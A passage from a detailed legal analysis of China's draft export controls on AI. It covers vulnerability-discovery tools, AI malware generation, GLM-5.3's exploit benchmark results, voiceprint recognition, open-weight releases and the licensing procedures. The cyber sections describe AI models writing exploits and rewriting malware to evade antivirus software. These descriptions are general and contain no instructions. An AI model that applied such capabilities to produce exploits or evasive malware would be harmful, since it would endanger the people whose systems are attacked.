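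A minimum level of performance would be hard to define. The ministries could count the unknown flaws that a tool finds in a fixed set of programs, but the count would fall as other people found and repaired those flaws. They could instead plant flaws and measure the share the tool finds, but that test would work only until the answers leaked into a model's training data.

China already controls information about vulnerabilities. Under rules in force since September 2021, makers of network products must report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days of discovering them. Nobody may give an unpublished vulnerability to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. The draft would also control the method of finding vulnerabilities. If a Shenzhen company licensed its vulnerability-finding system to a bank in Singapore, the bank could find vulnerabilities on its own, and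 Beijing might never hear of them. A licence requirement would at least let officials consider that before the system left China.

The catalogue has covered this subject before. The August 2020 amendment included an entry on "information countermeasures", which required a licence for technology used to discover vulnerabilities or to write and implant malicious code. That entry may not have survived the 2023 cuts, so an exporter would need to check whether it is still in force. If it is, the draft's main changes are to name AI explicitly and to move AI-written malicious code from the restricted class to the prohibited one. Exporting a conventional program that writes malicious code would then require a licence, while exporting an AI-driven program that does the same job would be prohibited.

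### Why defenders and attackers want the same tool

SecurityLab's *Великая китайская нейростена* (2026), an article on a Russian security news site, says of the draft that automated searching helps specialists find errors but can also help someone prepare an attack. A description of a flaw is as useful for exploiting it as for repairing it.

Whether a tool that finds software flaws helps attackers or defenders more depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly users install the repair. Suppose a tool finds a flaw in a popular router. The maker needs 30 days to write a repair, and most owners take another 60 to install it. An attacker who found the same flaw on the same day would have up to 90 days to use it. If the maker had run the tool before selling the router, it could have fixed the flaw before an attacker could use it.

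Defenders gain most when they search for software flaws early, and they usually have the source code, which makes the search easier. Attackers need only one flaw that everyone else has missed. It is hard to say in general which side benefits more from a better tool, and the answer probably differs between a large software company that releases patches every week and a hospital with 15-year-old equipment.

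This is a reasonable argument for a licence, because an official can ask who the buyer is, but the commerce ministry has not made it. The spokesperson warned of attacks on sensitive systems when discussing technologies "such as" the generation of malicious code. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) extends the warning to vulnerability discovery, which is consistent with the Chinese wording but not stated in it.

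### Where the licence ends and the ban begins

Going by their names, the restricted entry covers finding flaws and the prohibited entry covers generating and mutating malicious code. An attack involves several steps between finding a flaw and generating the code.

| What the AI technology does | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Finds an unknown flaw and an input that crashes the program | Licence |
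| Writes a repair | Neither entry |
| Writes an exploit that takes control of the program | Unclear |
| Writes software that steals files after a break-in | Ban |
| Rewrites that software so that antivirus programs miss it | Ban |

Exploits are difficult to classify. An exploit is code or data that uses a flaw to make a program follow someone else's instructions. Security testers write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, since many crashes turn out to be harmless. Their exploits usually end by doing something trivial, such as opening the calculator, and an attacker can often replace only that last part. If "malicious code" includes every working exploit, the ban would cover tools that testers use every week. If it includes only code with a harmful final part, a company could get a licence for a system that does nearly all of an attacker's work.

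Other rules address this problem by distinguishing between purposes. China's 2021 rules ban the supply of tools made "specially" to exploit flaws for harmful activity. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls and to which China does not belong, restricts certain technology for intrusion software. In 2017 its members exempted exchanges for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to attacks, after security researchers complained that the controls obstructed their work. A similar exemption in the Chinese draft would spare a company in Hangzhou from waiting for approval before sending a foreign software maker its method for reproducing a flaw.

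A strong general-purpose model can do everything in the table, so its weights would be both restricted and prohibited if the entries covered everything a model can do. As with the malicious-code ban, it makes more sense to apply the restricted entry to what a developer adds to a general model. A program that directs the model through a codebase, tests its suggestions and discards false alarms is vulnerability-discovery technology. A set of exercises that trains a model to find memory errors probably is too. The exporter would check the underlying model against the large-model entry.

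This reading also has a weakness, because a buyer can turn some search systems into attack systems by rewriting a page of instructions. The model in these systems can already carry out attacks. An official who approved the search system for a Brazilian bank could not tell from the code how the bank's contractors would use it two years later.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released its general-purpose model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to EconoTimes, the company said the model's cyber abilities had advanced faster than it expected during post-training, the stage after the main training run. That suggests a developer may not know in advance whether its next model will be good at cyber tasks.

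EconoTimes also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found GLM-5.3 the most capable at cyber tasks of the open-weight models it evaluated. The model was about four months behind the leading American models on the center's combined benchmarks.

Anthropic, an American competitor, compared GLM-5.3 with its own Claude Mythos Preview on tests of exploitation.

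| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, successful end-to-end exploits | 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) | 56 of 410 attempts (13.7%) |
| Separate set of 100 tasks, full control-flow hijacks | 4% of trials | 6% of trials |

In a control-flow hijack, the attacker decides which instructions the program runs next, which usually means taking over the program. The two models' ExploitBench scores are too close to tell which model is better. They differ by 1.5 percentage points, and the margin of error on that difference would be about 4.6 points if the attempts were independent.

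A success rate of 12% may sound low, but an attacker can try again. With independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − 0.878¹⁰ ≈ 0.73

The real figure for a given target could be much higher or lower. A model may succeed nearly every time on easy targets and never on hard ones, in which case repeated attempts help very little. If Annex 1 sets a threshold based on success rates, it would need to specify how many attempts a model gets and whether the rate is per attempt or per target.

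GLM-5.3, a Chinese model anyone can download, performs about as well on this benchmark as a strong American model. Anthropic ran its tests in isolated environments, however. A company's live network has monitoring software and staff who may notice an intruder, so the scores don't show how often GLM-5.3 would succeed in a real attack.

### Whether GLM-5.3 would meet the entry's wording

The draft does not name GLM-5.3, and the restricted entry probably does not cover it as a general model, unless Annex 1 contains a performance figure that the model reaches. The broadest reading of the entry would cover GLM-5.3 because people can use it to help find vulnerabilities, but that reading would also cover any other model that reads code well.

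Even if there were such a figure, the American scores would not show whether a model falls under the restricted entry, because they measure exploitation and the entry is about discovery. A model could be good at exploiting flaws that others have identified but poor at finding new ones. A test for this entry would have to give the model a program without saying whether it has a flaw or where the flaw is.

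The question has little practical effect on the weights that Z.ai has already published, because of the public-domain exclusion, but it matters more for what the company has kept private. If Z.ai used a private collection of security exercises in post-training, that collection and the method for using it would fit the entry's wording much more closely than the model does. A foreign partner that received them could use them to give a different model the same skill. If any of the exercises rewarded the model for writing code that escaped detection, the company would also have to consider the ban.

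### Recognising people by their voices

Voiceprint recognition identifies who is speaking, whatever they say. The software converts a recording into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that describe the voice, then compares the list with one made from an earlier recording. If the two are similar enough, it reports a match. The operator chooses how similar they must be. A stricter setting accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine speakers.

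A control point for voiceprint recognition should state the number of stored voices, the length of the recording and the amount of background noise, as well as an accuracy figure. Accuracy alone would not distinguish a bank's system that checks a caller against one customer's voiceprint from a police system that searches for an unknown voice among a million stored ones. The police search is much harder because errors add up across the stored voices. If both systems wrongly match 0.1% of strangers, one impostor in a thousand gets past the bank's check, while the police search produces about 1,000 false matches.

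Searching many voices is the more sensitive use because it can pick a person out of intercepted phone calls. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the Chinese speech company iFlytek was helping the police develop such a system. A foreign intelligence service might want the technology for the same purpose, or to learn how to avoid recognition in China.

Voice cloning is another reason for concern. In a July 2026 warning, *注意！“耳听”可能真的“为虚”*, China's Ministry of State Security said that mainstream commercial services now need only three to five seconds of speech to copy a voice, and that ordinary listeners recognise high-quality synthetic speech less than half the time. The warning does not mention export controls, but cloning is closely related to speaker recognition. Google researchers showed in 2018 that the part of a system trained to tell speakers apart can also guide a speech synthesiser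 towards a particular person's voice.

Know-how for recognising voices can therefore help someone forge them. It also helps catch forgeries, because a bank's system has to reject good copies of a customer's voice as well as other people's voices. It is unclear whether the entry covers software that only detects synthetic speech. If it does, Chinese companies would need a licence to export a defence against a type of fraud that their government is warning about.

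Stored voiceprints are data, so they come under different rules. China's privacy law treats biometric information as sensitive, and a company generally needs a government security assessment if it transfers such data out of China for more than 10,000 people in a year. A company that exported a recognition system together with its customers' voiceprints could need both that assessment and a technology licence.

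### The speech, language and recommendation entries already in force

The catalogue has restricted some speech technology since 2020. The American law firm Akin Gump quotes the earlier control point on AI interfaces in *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment to the Catalogs* (2022). It included speech recognition, microphone arrays, waking a device by voice and understanding a user's request. In December 2022 the ministries proposed narrowing it to interfaces for Chinese and minority languages. 段, 鲁 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun explain in *因时而变* (2024) that the final 2023 version further cut back or refined several of the newer technology entries in response to industry comments. They expected the changes to help internet and AI companies expand abroad.

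| Technology | What it tries to work out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI speech interfaces | What a person is saying or asking for | Restricted since 2020, later revised |
| Personalised recommendation | What a person will want to see | Restricted since 2020 |
| Voiceprint recognition | Who is speaking | Proposed for restriction |
| AI-assisted vulnerability discovery | Where software is weak | Proposed for restriction |

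The existing control points mostly concern consumer technology, including the recommendation system behind TikTok. When the ministries added them, China said it wanted to "safeguard national economic security" (Taipei Times, 2020). The new items have much more obvious uses in policing, espionage and attacks on computer systems.

A limit to Chinese and minority languages would also narrow the voiceprint entry less. A speech recogniser trained on Mandarin is of little use for Portuguese, but a voiceprint system relies largely on the sound of the voice and can work in a language it was not trained on, though usually with more errors. A Chinese company could therefore be free to export its English-language speech recogniser while its voiceprint software is restricted, even if both run in the same smart speaker. It could still sell the finished speaker abroad, but if it licensed the underlying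 software to a foreign manufacturer, it would have to check each part against the relevant entry.

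## Which transfers abroad would count as exports, including open-weight releases

A Chinese company would need a licence to move a restricted AI technology out of China, but not to let foreign customers use it over the internet. In answers reproduced by 新华网, the ministry's spokesperson says the test is whether restricted technology leaves China, and applies it to the usual ways of selling AI abroad. A laboratory would also need a licence to publish a restricted model's weights for the first time, but the ministry promises to grant it almost as soon as the laboratory files.

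| Treatment under the draft | Cases |
|---|---|
| Not an export of model technology | API calls, apps and websites, software as a service, lightweight models on users' devices |
| Automatic licence | New open-source releases, the company's own cloud abroad, computing centres it builds and runs abroad, chip manufacture abroad, joint research with foreign resources, work on international standards |
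| Full licence | Other installation of a restricted model abroad |
| Outside the controls | Technology that is already public |

The first two lists are open-ended because the Chinese text ends each with a word meaning "and so on". A company whose case resembles the listed examples could ask for the same treatment but couldn't count on it.

The test follows the existing Regulations, which define a technology export as a transfer from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. It depends on where the technology goes, so a Shanghai company that shows its source code to a German engineer in its own office would not be exporting it. American rules treat that kind of disclosure as an export to the engineer's home country, and China's dual-use rules also cover giving a controlled item to a foreigner.

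### Using a restricted model from abroad

Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to use ERNIE 5.0, Baidu's closed model, to summarise loan applications. The simplest way is through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The bank's software sends each application to Baidu's servers in China, which run the model and send back a summary. The weights never leave China, and Baidu can end the service at any time. Baidu would not need an export licence for this, even though the model is restricted.

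An app or website works the same way but adds a user interface. Software as a service is a complete program that the supplier runs on its own servers, such as an accounting system with a built-in assistant. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing seems to prefer that companies sell their services to foreigners while keeping the research and the rights to it in China (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026).

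ERNIE's answers leave China, and a foreign developer that collected enough of them could train its own model to imitate ERNIE and gain some of its ability. This doesn't appear to count as a transfer under the ministry's test, so Baidu would have to prevent it through its terms of service and limits on use.

The exemptions describe how a customer reaches the model but don't specify where the servers are. Beijing is about 17,600 kilometres from São Paulo, and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a request from São Paulo to a server in Beijing and its answer need at least 0.18 seconds in transit. That delay hardly matters for a loan summary but is awkward in a spoken conversation. Some customers also can't legally send their records to China.

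A company that wanted to serve Brazilians from a data centre in Brazil would first have to copy the weights there. That copying would count as an export, even though the customers' API calls still would not.

Unlike the rest of the exempt group, lightweight models on users' devices have weights that leave China, inside a phone or a car. The restricted model itself would be far too big for such devices, since two trillion parameters take up a terabyte even at half a byte each. A developer would instead use the large model to train a small one with perhaps four billion parameters, which takes up two gigabytes. The small model would normally fall below the size and compute thresholds, so the exemption mainly settles whether it counts as part of the large model's technology.

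"Lightweight" has no published size limit. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 35 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, and an expensive desktop computer can run it. The exemption could also conflict with the control on models trained on important data, which has no minimum size. If a phone maker put a lightweight model trained on such data in handsets for sale in Europe, the exemption, read literally, would cover the model, even though a skilled buyer might be able to extract its weights.

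### Installing the model on foreign servers

The Jakarta bank may prefer to run ERNIE in its own data centre, so that its customers' records stay there and Baidu cannot cut off the service. Baidu would then have to deliver the weights and the software that runs them, and the bank's engineers could copy, study and alter both.

The ministry calls this overseas local deployment and counts it as an export. Baidu would need a full licence, and the bank would have to wait for it. According to 荣, the controls cover the substantive local deployment of a restricted model that its developer has not published.

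If Baidu offered customers abroad a locked server that kept the weights encrypted, it would be safer applying for a licence. Baidu could argue that the server is a product, and the draft does not restrict products, but the ministry's answer on local deployment is more specific and contains no exception for encryption. The encryption could be a good reason for officials to grant the licence.

A third arrangement falls between API access and installing the model on the bank's own servers. Baidu could put the model in a data centre it owned in Indonesia and let the bank use it from there. Baidu's staff would hold the weights, and the bank would see only the answers. The ministry says deployment on a company's own overseas cloud "may" qualify for an automatic licence because the risk is relatively easy to control.

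This favours large groups such as Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, which already run data centres abroad. Start-ups usually rent servers, and the published answer doesn't cover rented servers or those that belong to a joint venture. If a start-up rented from Alibaba's cloud in Singapore, officials might accept the arrangement because the operator is Chinese, even though the start-up doesn't own the cloud.

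Researchers at major Chinese laboratories are asking whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers, according to a Reuters report that EconoTimes summarises. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia's chips.

The ministry's test is a poor fit for training abroad. If a company sends code and data from China to a data centre in Malaysia and trains a model there, the code may well be restricted technology, but the weights are created outside China. If the company later sells the weights to a customer in Dubai and sends them directly from Malaysia, they never pass from inside China to outside. On a literal reading, only the code was an export, although the customer wants the weights. The ministries could close this gap by treating the weights as part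 of the technology that the company sent to Malaysia.

### The other cases for an automatic licence

Automatic licences cover quite different kinds of transfer. Exporters still need a licence in these cases, but the ministry says they can "basically" export as soon as they file.

A Chinese company that builds and runs a computing centre abroad has to take its cluster software and know-how there, but the technology stays with its own staff. A Chinese company that has a chip made abroad has to send the factory its design files, and it gets a finished chip in return. An engineer who helps write an international standard may have to explain to the committee how a Chinese company's network works, and the company gets a standard that suits its products.

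Joint research is the broadest case and the easiest to abuse. The ministry refers to joint research and development that uses overseas resources, which could mean foreign scientists, data or computers. A Chinese laboratory and a Brazilian university might share an unfinished model and work on it together. But a company could also label the handover of a finished model as joint research if the buyer contributed a few engineers. The final rules would need conditions on who may keep the technology when the project ends.

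The spokesperson also mentions automatic licences for restricted technology needed for a public health emergency or humanitarian relief. The spokesperson mentions them in the answer on biomedicine, so they may not apply to AI.

The ministry has promised to ease exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for joint work on skills, technology and rules. None of the organisation's 29 founding signatories was a major Western democracy, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Asia Society's account of July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. The ministry hasn't said whether a bank in a member country could receive ERNIE under an automatic licence.

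### Moving a company and its code to Singapore

Suppose a founder in Hangzhou has built an agent that meets the thresholds for restricted technology and wants to run the company from Singapore to be closer to foreign investors. The rules treat the steps in this move differently. The Ministry of Commerce's announcement requires registration when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control.

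| Step | Treatment now | Treatment under the final catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| The founder moves to Singapore without the technology | No registration | No licence |
| The Hangzhou company assigns its code to a Singapore company | Registration | Full licence |
| It keeps the code but licenses it to the Singapore company | Registration | Full licence |
| The Singapore company takes over the Hangzhou company, and the code stays there | Registration | Unclear |
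| The team writes new code in Singapore | Probably none | Probably none |

The result would be the same even if the founder owned the Singapore company outright, because a company incorporated there is a foreign party regardless of who owns it. A relocation also doesn't fit any of the automatic-licence cases, unless the ministry accepts it as joint research, which seems unlikely.

The takeover goes beyond the ministry's general test because the code can stay on a server in Hangzhou while the right to control it passes abroad. If officials waited for a file to cross the border, a foreign buyer could take control first and have the code sent over later. Registration gives officials notice of the takeover, but the published answers leave open whether the final catalogue would also require a licence for it.

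The Manus case shows why officials care about such transfers. The company became known for its AI agent in spring 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the deal. Manus announced in August that it had called off the sale. 荣, who recounts this history, reports that a research institute at Fudan University criticised such moves as "going abroad by taking a bath", meaning that a company first washes off its Chinese origins.

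The catalogue had no entry on agents in 2025. If the draft had been in force then, and the agent had met its numerical thresholds, the ministries could have reviewed the technology when Manus moved abroad, about six months before Meta's offer. They would not have had to undo a sale that the two companies had already agreed to.

The catalogue would still not cover a founder who left early. If the team moved to Singapore with a rough prototype below every threshold and wrote the better version there, the restricted technology would never have been in China. Engineers also take much of their know-how with them, and officials can't easily tell which of it they learned in Hangzhou. 荣 sees a division of labour between the catalogue, which identifies the technology, and the State Council's outbound investment rules, in force since 1 July 2026, which govern the movement of people and shares.

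### Publishing new weights

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing has trained a model with three trillion parameters and wants to publish the weights on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. Soon after the upload, anyone in the world could download weights that had previously existed only on the laboratory's own machines.

The announcement excludes AI technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. A new model's weights are not yet public when its developer starts uploading them, so the exclusion can't cover that upload. 财新网 likewise places models that developers have already released outside the controls and describes future releases as eligible for an automatic licence. Token Runner also concludes that new open-source releases are not exempt.

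The licence would therefore apply only to the first publication of the weights. The exclusion would cover every later copy of them, so the laboratory could install the model on a Jakarta bank's servers the next day without another licence.

**What counts as public.** DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell copies as long as they keep the copyright notice. 荣 treats the model as fully in the public domain even though DeepSeek still owns the copyright, so the phrase can't have its usual copyright meaning, in which nobody owns the work. It is less clear how the ministries would treat weights that only approved applicants can download, or weights whose licence forbids commercial use.

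The exclusion also covers only what the developer has released. Most open-weight developers publish the weights and a technical paper but keep much of their training code and data private. A foreign partner could use the published weights freely, but the developer would need a licence to send the partner its unpublished training code.

A Beijing laboratory could post its weights on ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site in China, copy them to Hugging Face an hour later, and argue that they were already public when they left the country. If that argument succeeded, any laboratory could avoid needing the automatic licence by doing the same. The ministry presumably counts the first posting on any site that foreigners can reach as the export, since otherwise it would have had little reason to put open-source releases on the list.

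The top-ten test has the same gap for open releases as for secretly trained models, because a new model normally has no public score. If the model meets neither the size test nor the compute test, the laboratory needs no licence to upload it. The model may rank fifth in the world a week later, but by then it is public and therefore excluded from the controls. Read literally, the top-ten test would apply to an open release only if outsiders had already been able to evaluate the model, for example through an API.

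EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that the rankings can be based on performance, use or efficiency. If rankings by use qualify, the test could cover popularity lists such as OpenRouter's, where small, cheap Chinese models have often led. More open releases would then need the automatic licence, including updates to models that are far from the most capable.

**Early copies.** Open-weight laboratories often send a new model to hosting companies and chip makers shortly before release so that it runs well on the first day. If the recipient is foreign, the laboratory is transferring unpublished weights to a chosen company abroad. An automatic licence for the coming release might cover these early copies, but the published answers don't mention them. A cautious laboratory would include the foreign recipients in its filing or wait until release to give them the model.

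The exclusion mentions already published papers, but the list of automatic-licence cases doesn't mention new ones. To get an automatic licence, a team that wanted to present unpublished restricted know-how at a conference abroad would have to rely on the "and so on" at the end of that list. American export rules avoid part of this problem by also exempting manuscripts that researchers submit to journals and conferences for publication. A similar exemption in the final catalogue would help Chinese universities.

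### Whether an open release already requires registration

Exporters don't need one of the new licences until the final catalogue takes effect, but they do have to register. The situations that require registration include licensing a technology in China for use abroad, for example by licensing intellectual property. An open licence fits the plain meaning of those words because it gives everyone in the world permission to use the model.

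An exporter has to give the ministry the recipient, the destination country and the expected value of the deal, which suggests that officials mainly had ordinary contracts in mind. An open release has no single recipient or destination, and its price is zero. The Regulations also refer to trade, investment and cooperation, and giving something away to strangers isn't obviously any of these.

Companies have acted on the broader reading. MiniMax told the Hong Kong exchange that technology export registration with the commerce ministry was "required" for open release and overseas licensing, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). That is MiniMax's wording, not the ministry's, but a listed company has good reason to choose its words carefully. 玉渊谭天 reports that DeepSeek also registered and then completed open release and overseas licensing.

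MiniMax registered both recently released and forthcoming models. It is unclear why it registered the released ones, since the controls should not cover anything already public. MiniMax may have released them after 16 October, or released them earlier and wanted to sell separate commercial licences. It may also have registered them as a precaution.

Registration also applies to exports that have begun but not finished. The exclusion for public technology seems to keep this rule from covering public download pages, which could otherwise count as exports that never finish because new users keep copying the file. Nothing in the announcement suggests that laboratories have to register every open model they have ever released.

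English-language coverage made the registrations sound more like permission than they were. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) translates 玉渊谭天 as saying that the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". In the original Chinese, 玉渊谭天 says that they completed the registration, the open release and the overseas licensing, and does not mention approval. Registration is not a licence. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners could already use both companies' models.

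### Three models as tests

According to the US standards institute NIST, Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and its weights two weeks later. The weights had therefore been public for about seven weeks when the ministries published the draft, so the exclusion covers them regardless of what the model can do in a cyberattack. A 22 October EconoTimes article cites NIST's dates, but its headline links the proposed controls to the weights going public, which could give the impression that Zhipu released them after the announcement.

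For two weeks in August, foreigners could use Zhipu's model as a service while its weights were still private. If the final catalogue had applied then, the service would have been exempt, but Zhipu would have needed a licence to install a restricted version for a foreign customer. Independent testers would also have had time to rank the model before the weights came out, and a place in the top ten would have made the later release a restricted export.

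Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 are both above the size threshold. AKE's *China* (2026), a risk consultancy note, reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it larger than ERNIE, and that independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks. The controls do not cover Kimi K3 because it is an open-weight model released in July 2026.

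| Transfer | Kimi K3, open weights | ERNIE 5.0, closed |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customer uses an API | Free | Free |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Free | Automatic licence possible |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Free | Full licence |
| First publication of the weights | Already happened | Automatic licence |
| Transfer of unpublished training code to a foreign company | Full licence | Full licence |

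Because installation is treated more strictly than publication, Baidu could get around a refusal to export ERNIE. If officials refused to let it supply the weights to one bank in Jakarta, Baidu could file to publish them for everyone, receive an automatic licence, and then install the public version at the bank. Baidu probably wouldn't do this, because its competitors would get the model for free. But a company that cared less about secrecy could use this route, unless the ministry kept the power to refuse.

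Also, only the published version of Kimi K3 is free of the licence requirement. When Moonshot trains a successor of similar size, it will need a licence for the new weights, and it might need one for a large update to K3.

### The argument over open models

Soon after the announcement, some foreign developers began to worry that Beijing would cut off the open models they depended on, based on the claim that a Chinese laboratory would need the government's permission to release its largest models. Catherine Thorbecke describes this anxiety in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), noting that start-ups and research institutions around the world have turned to Chinese models as an alternative to American ones.

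Under the draft, a new open release of a restricted model would need a licence, whereas no earlier catalogue entry covered large models in general. The ministry's promises support the common argument that this licence would be close to automatic. The disagreement is about how officials would use the licence requirement.

China already uses automatic licences to monitor trade in certain goods, and the Foreign Trade Law obliges officials to grant them to anyone who applies properly. If the same rule applied to model weights, the licence would be little more than a notice to the ministry. But that rule is about goods, and the spokesperson promised only that exporters could "basically" export on filing. The published answers don't give a deadline for a decision or make clear whether officials could refuse, ask for safety tests or delay a release while they examined the model.

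Events earlier in 2026 support both sides. Reuters reported in July that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Around the same time, leaders of Chinese laboratories told visitors to the Shanghai conference that the government was not pressing them to close their models, Asia Society reports. The discussions may have involved only some companies, or the leaders may have preferred not to mention them.

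President Xi called for open source and openness at that conference, and some observers took this as a decision to leave open models alone. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that Xi's next point was about risk awareness and control, and argued that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. The draft fits that reading well, because it requires a licence for the largest open models but includes a promise not to use the licence to hold them back.

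玉渊谭天 reported on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had finished registering. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) cites an analyst at a large brokerage, who said that foreign customers who had held off because of legal uncertainty might now trust Chinese models more. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses said companies had previously held back because they had to judge the limits for themselves. Both the analyst and the founder have an interest in good news, and two registrations by well-known companies don't show how fast officials would process a licence for an unknown company.

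Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is letting models flow abroad while making clear that it can stop them. The draft's structure supports this, because once large models are on the restricted list, the ministries could make open releases much harder by taking them off the automatic-licence list, without writing a new control on open source. Foreign developers would keep the weights they had already downloaded but could lose access to the next version.

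## How to register now and apply for a licence later

Since 16 October 2026, Chinese companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export any technology in Annex 1. They don't yet need the proposed licences, because the draft entries have no legal force until the ministries adopt a final catalogue. DeepSeek and MiniMax each registered within about a week. The ordinary licence procedure gives officials up to nine weeks, and that period can start late.

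Interim registration is easy to confuse with the contract registration that already applies to unlisted technology.

| Procedure | What it covers | When the exporter files | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim registration | Everything in Annex 1, until the final catalogue takes effect | Before the export | Nothing, on the face of the announcement |
| Contract registration | Technology that is free to export | After signing the contract | Whether the papers are in order |
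| Export licence | Restricted items in the catalogue in force | Before negotiating, and again after signing | Whether the export can go ahead |

A company that sells agent code to a buyer in Dubai in December 2026 may need both contract registration and interim registration. The draft entry doesn't restrict the code yet, so unless an older entry covers it, the code is still free to export and the company has to register the contract. Under the procedure described in CTILS's *FAQs regarding China Technology Import and Export Control*, the parties must show the contract registration certificate to the bank to complete foreign-exchange, tax and customs formalities. The October announcement mentions no certificate for interim registration, so it is unclear what proof a bank could ask for.

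### Registering a transfer

The exporter first has to decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. The ministry's spokesperson said in answers published by 华尔街见闻 that companies with difficulties could consult either ministry.

Registering when in doubt is easy now but could be awkward later. Suppose a company in Chengdu registers an agent because it might reach the 90% subtask figure. A year later, with the final catalogue in force, the company exports the same agent without a licence and says it scores only 86%. Officials could reasonably ask why the company registered it. A dated record of the test results, with a note that the registration was a precaution, would help the company answer.

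Next, the exporter checks whether the deal requires registration. The requirement covers transfers of ownership abroad, licences for use abroad, and changes to a foreign owner or controller. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

An ordinary API service doesn't seem to fit any of these, because a customer who only sends requests to a model gets neither ownership of its technology nor a licence to use that technology abroad. The ministry has said that API calls are not exports, but that statement refers to the final catalogue, and the announcement doesn't repeat it for registration.

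The company then files online through the technology trade section of the ministry's business platform. It identifies itself and the recipient, and gives the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value. The form is in Annex 2 and may require other details. A company that sends agent code and cluster software to one buyer at the same time can put both in one filing. If it sends the agent code to buyers in Jakarta and Dubai, it should normally file twice.

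The question about use matters most for agents. The draft would prohibit exports of high-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, so an exporter that enters "power grid control" as the use may be describing a transfer that will soon be illegal.

Exports that began before 16 October but are not finished also need registration. A three-year contract from 2025 with quarterly updates is a clear example, but a one-off delivery is harder to classify. If a company handed over its source code in September under a five-year licence, the delivery is complete, but the buyer will keep using the code until 2031. The announcement doesn't define completion or set a separate deadline for exports already under way, so the safest course is to register before sending anything more.

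### Whether registration can hold up a deal

Formally, interim registration is only a notification. The Ministry of Commerce's announcement sets no approval step, waiting period or deadline for an official reply, and it doesn't invalidate unregistered contracts.

Officials could still intervene after a company registers. The spokesperson said registration would show the ministry how much demand there was for these exports and help prevent export risks. It can help prevent risks only if officials are able to act on what companies tell them.

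The government can probably stop a registered deal before the catalogue is final. The spokesperson gave Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as the legal basis for registration. Before the law's latest revision, the article on the catalogue also let the ministry, with the State Council's approval, temporarily restrict or ban the export of a technology that was not yet listed. If Article 20 keeps that power, the ministry could use it to stop a registered deal. The government also has other tools, such as the foreign investment review it used against the sale of Manus.

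The duty to register covers both the technologies that the draft would ban and those that it would restrict. A company can therefore register the export of a technology the draft would ban, such as an AI-driven malware generator. The announcement doesn't forbid the export itself before the final catalogue takes effect, but other rules may. Registration doesn't replace a licence under an entry already in force, a dual-use licence or a data security assessment. It also gives officials the buyer's name and the destination before the export.

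### The licence procedure

Once the final catalogue takes effect, exporters of restricted items will have to follow the procedure in the Regulations on Technology Import and Export, unless they qualify for an automatic licence. The ordinary procedure has two rounds of official review, one before the contract and one after it.

| Step | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Application to export the technology | Exporter | Before substantive negotiation |
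| Trade and technical review | Local commerce and science departments | 30 working days |
| Letter of intent | Local commerce department | Valid for three years |
| Negotiation and signing | Exporter and buyer | While the letter is valid |
| Review of the signed contract | Local commerce department | 15 working days |
| Licence | Local commerce department | Contract takes effect on the day of issue |

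The Regulations name the national ministry as the authority, but Foley's *Seeking Approval for Export and Import of Restrictive Technologies in China* explains that the local commerce department conducts the first review together with its science counterpart. Under rules the two ministries issued in 2009, the trade review considers foreign trade policy, industrial policy and China's treaty obligations. The technical review considers national security and science policy.

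ByteDance applied to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau for a licence in September 2020, about four weeks after the catalogue began to cover its recommendation technology. No decision on the application became public.

Local review could lead to inconsistent decisions on AI applications. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen would probably handle most applications, and the published thresholds leave a lot to interpretation. One office might accept a company's own agent tests while another asks for tests by an outside laboratory.

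A favourable first review ends with a letter of intent, which is permission to negotiate. According to an introduction to the rules by the law firm Fieldfisher, importers may not negotiate in substance with the foreign party before they have this letter. The 2009 rules apply the same sequence to exports. Neither the Regulations nor the 2009 rules define substantive negotiation. Presumably, a first meeting or a product demonstration is safe, but agreeing a price or signing a binding term sheet is not.

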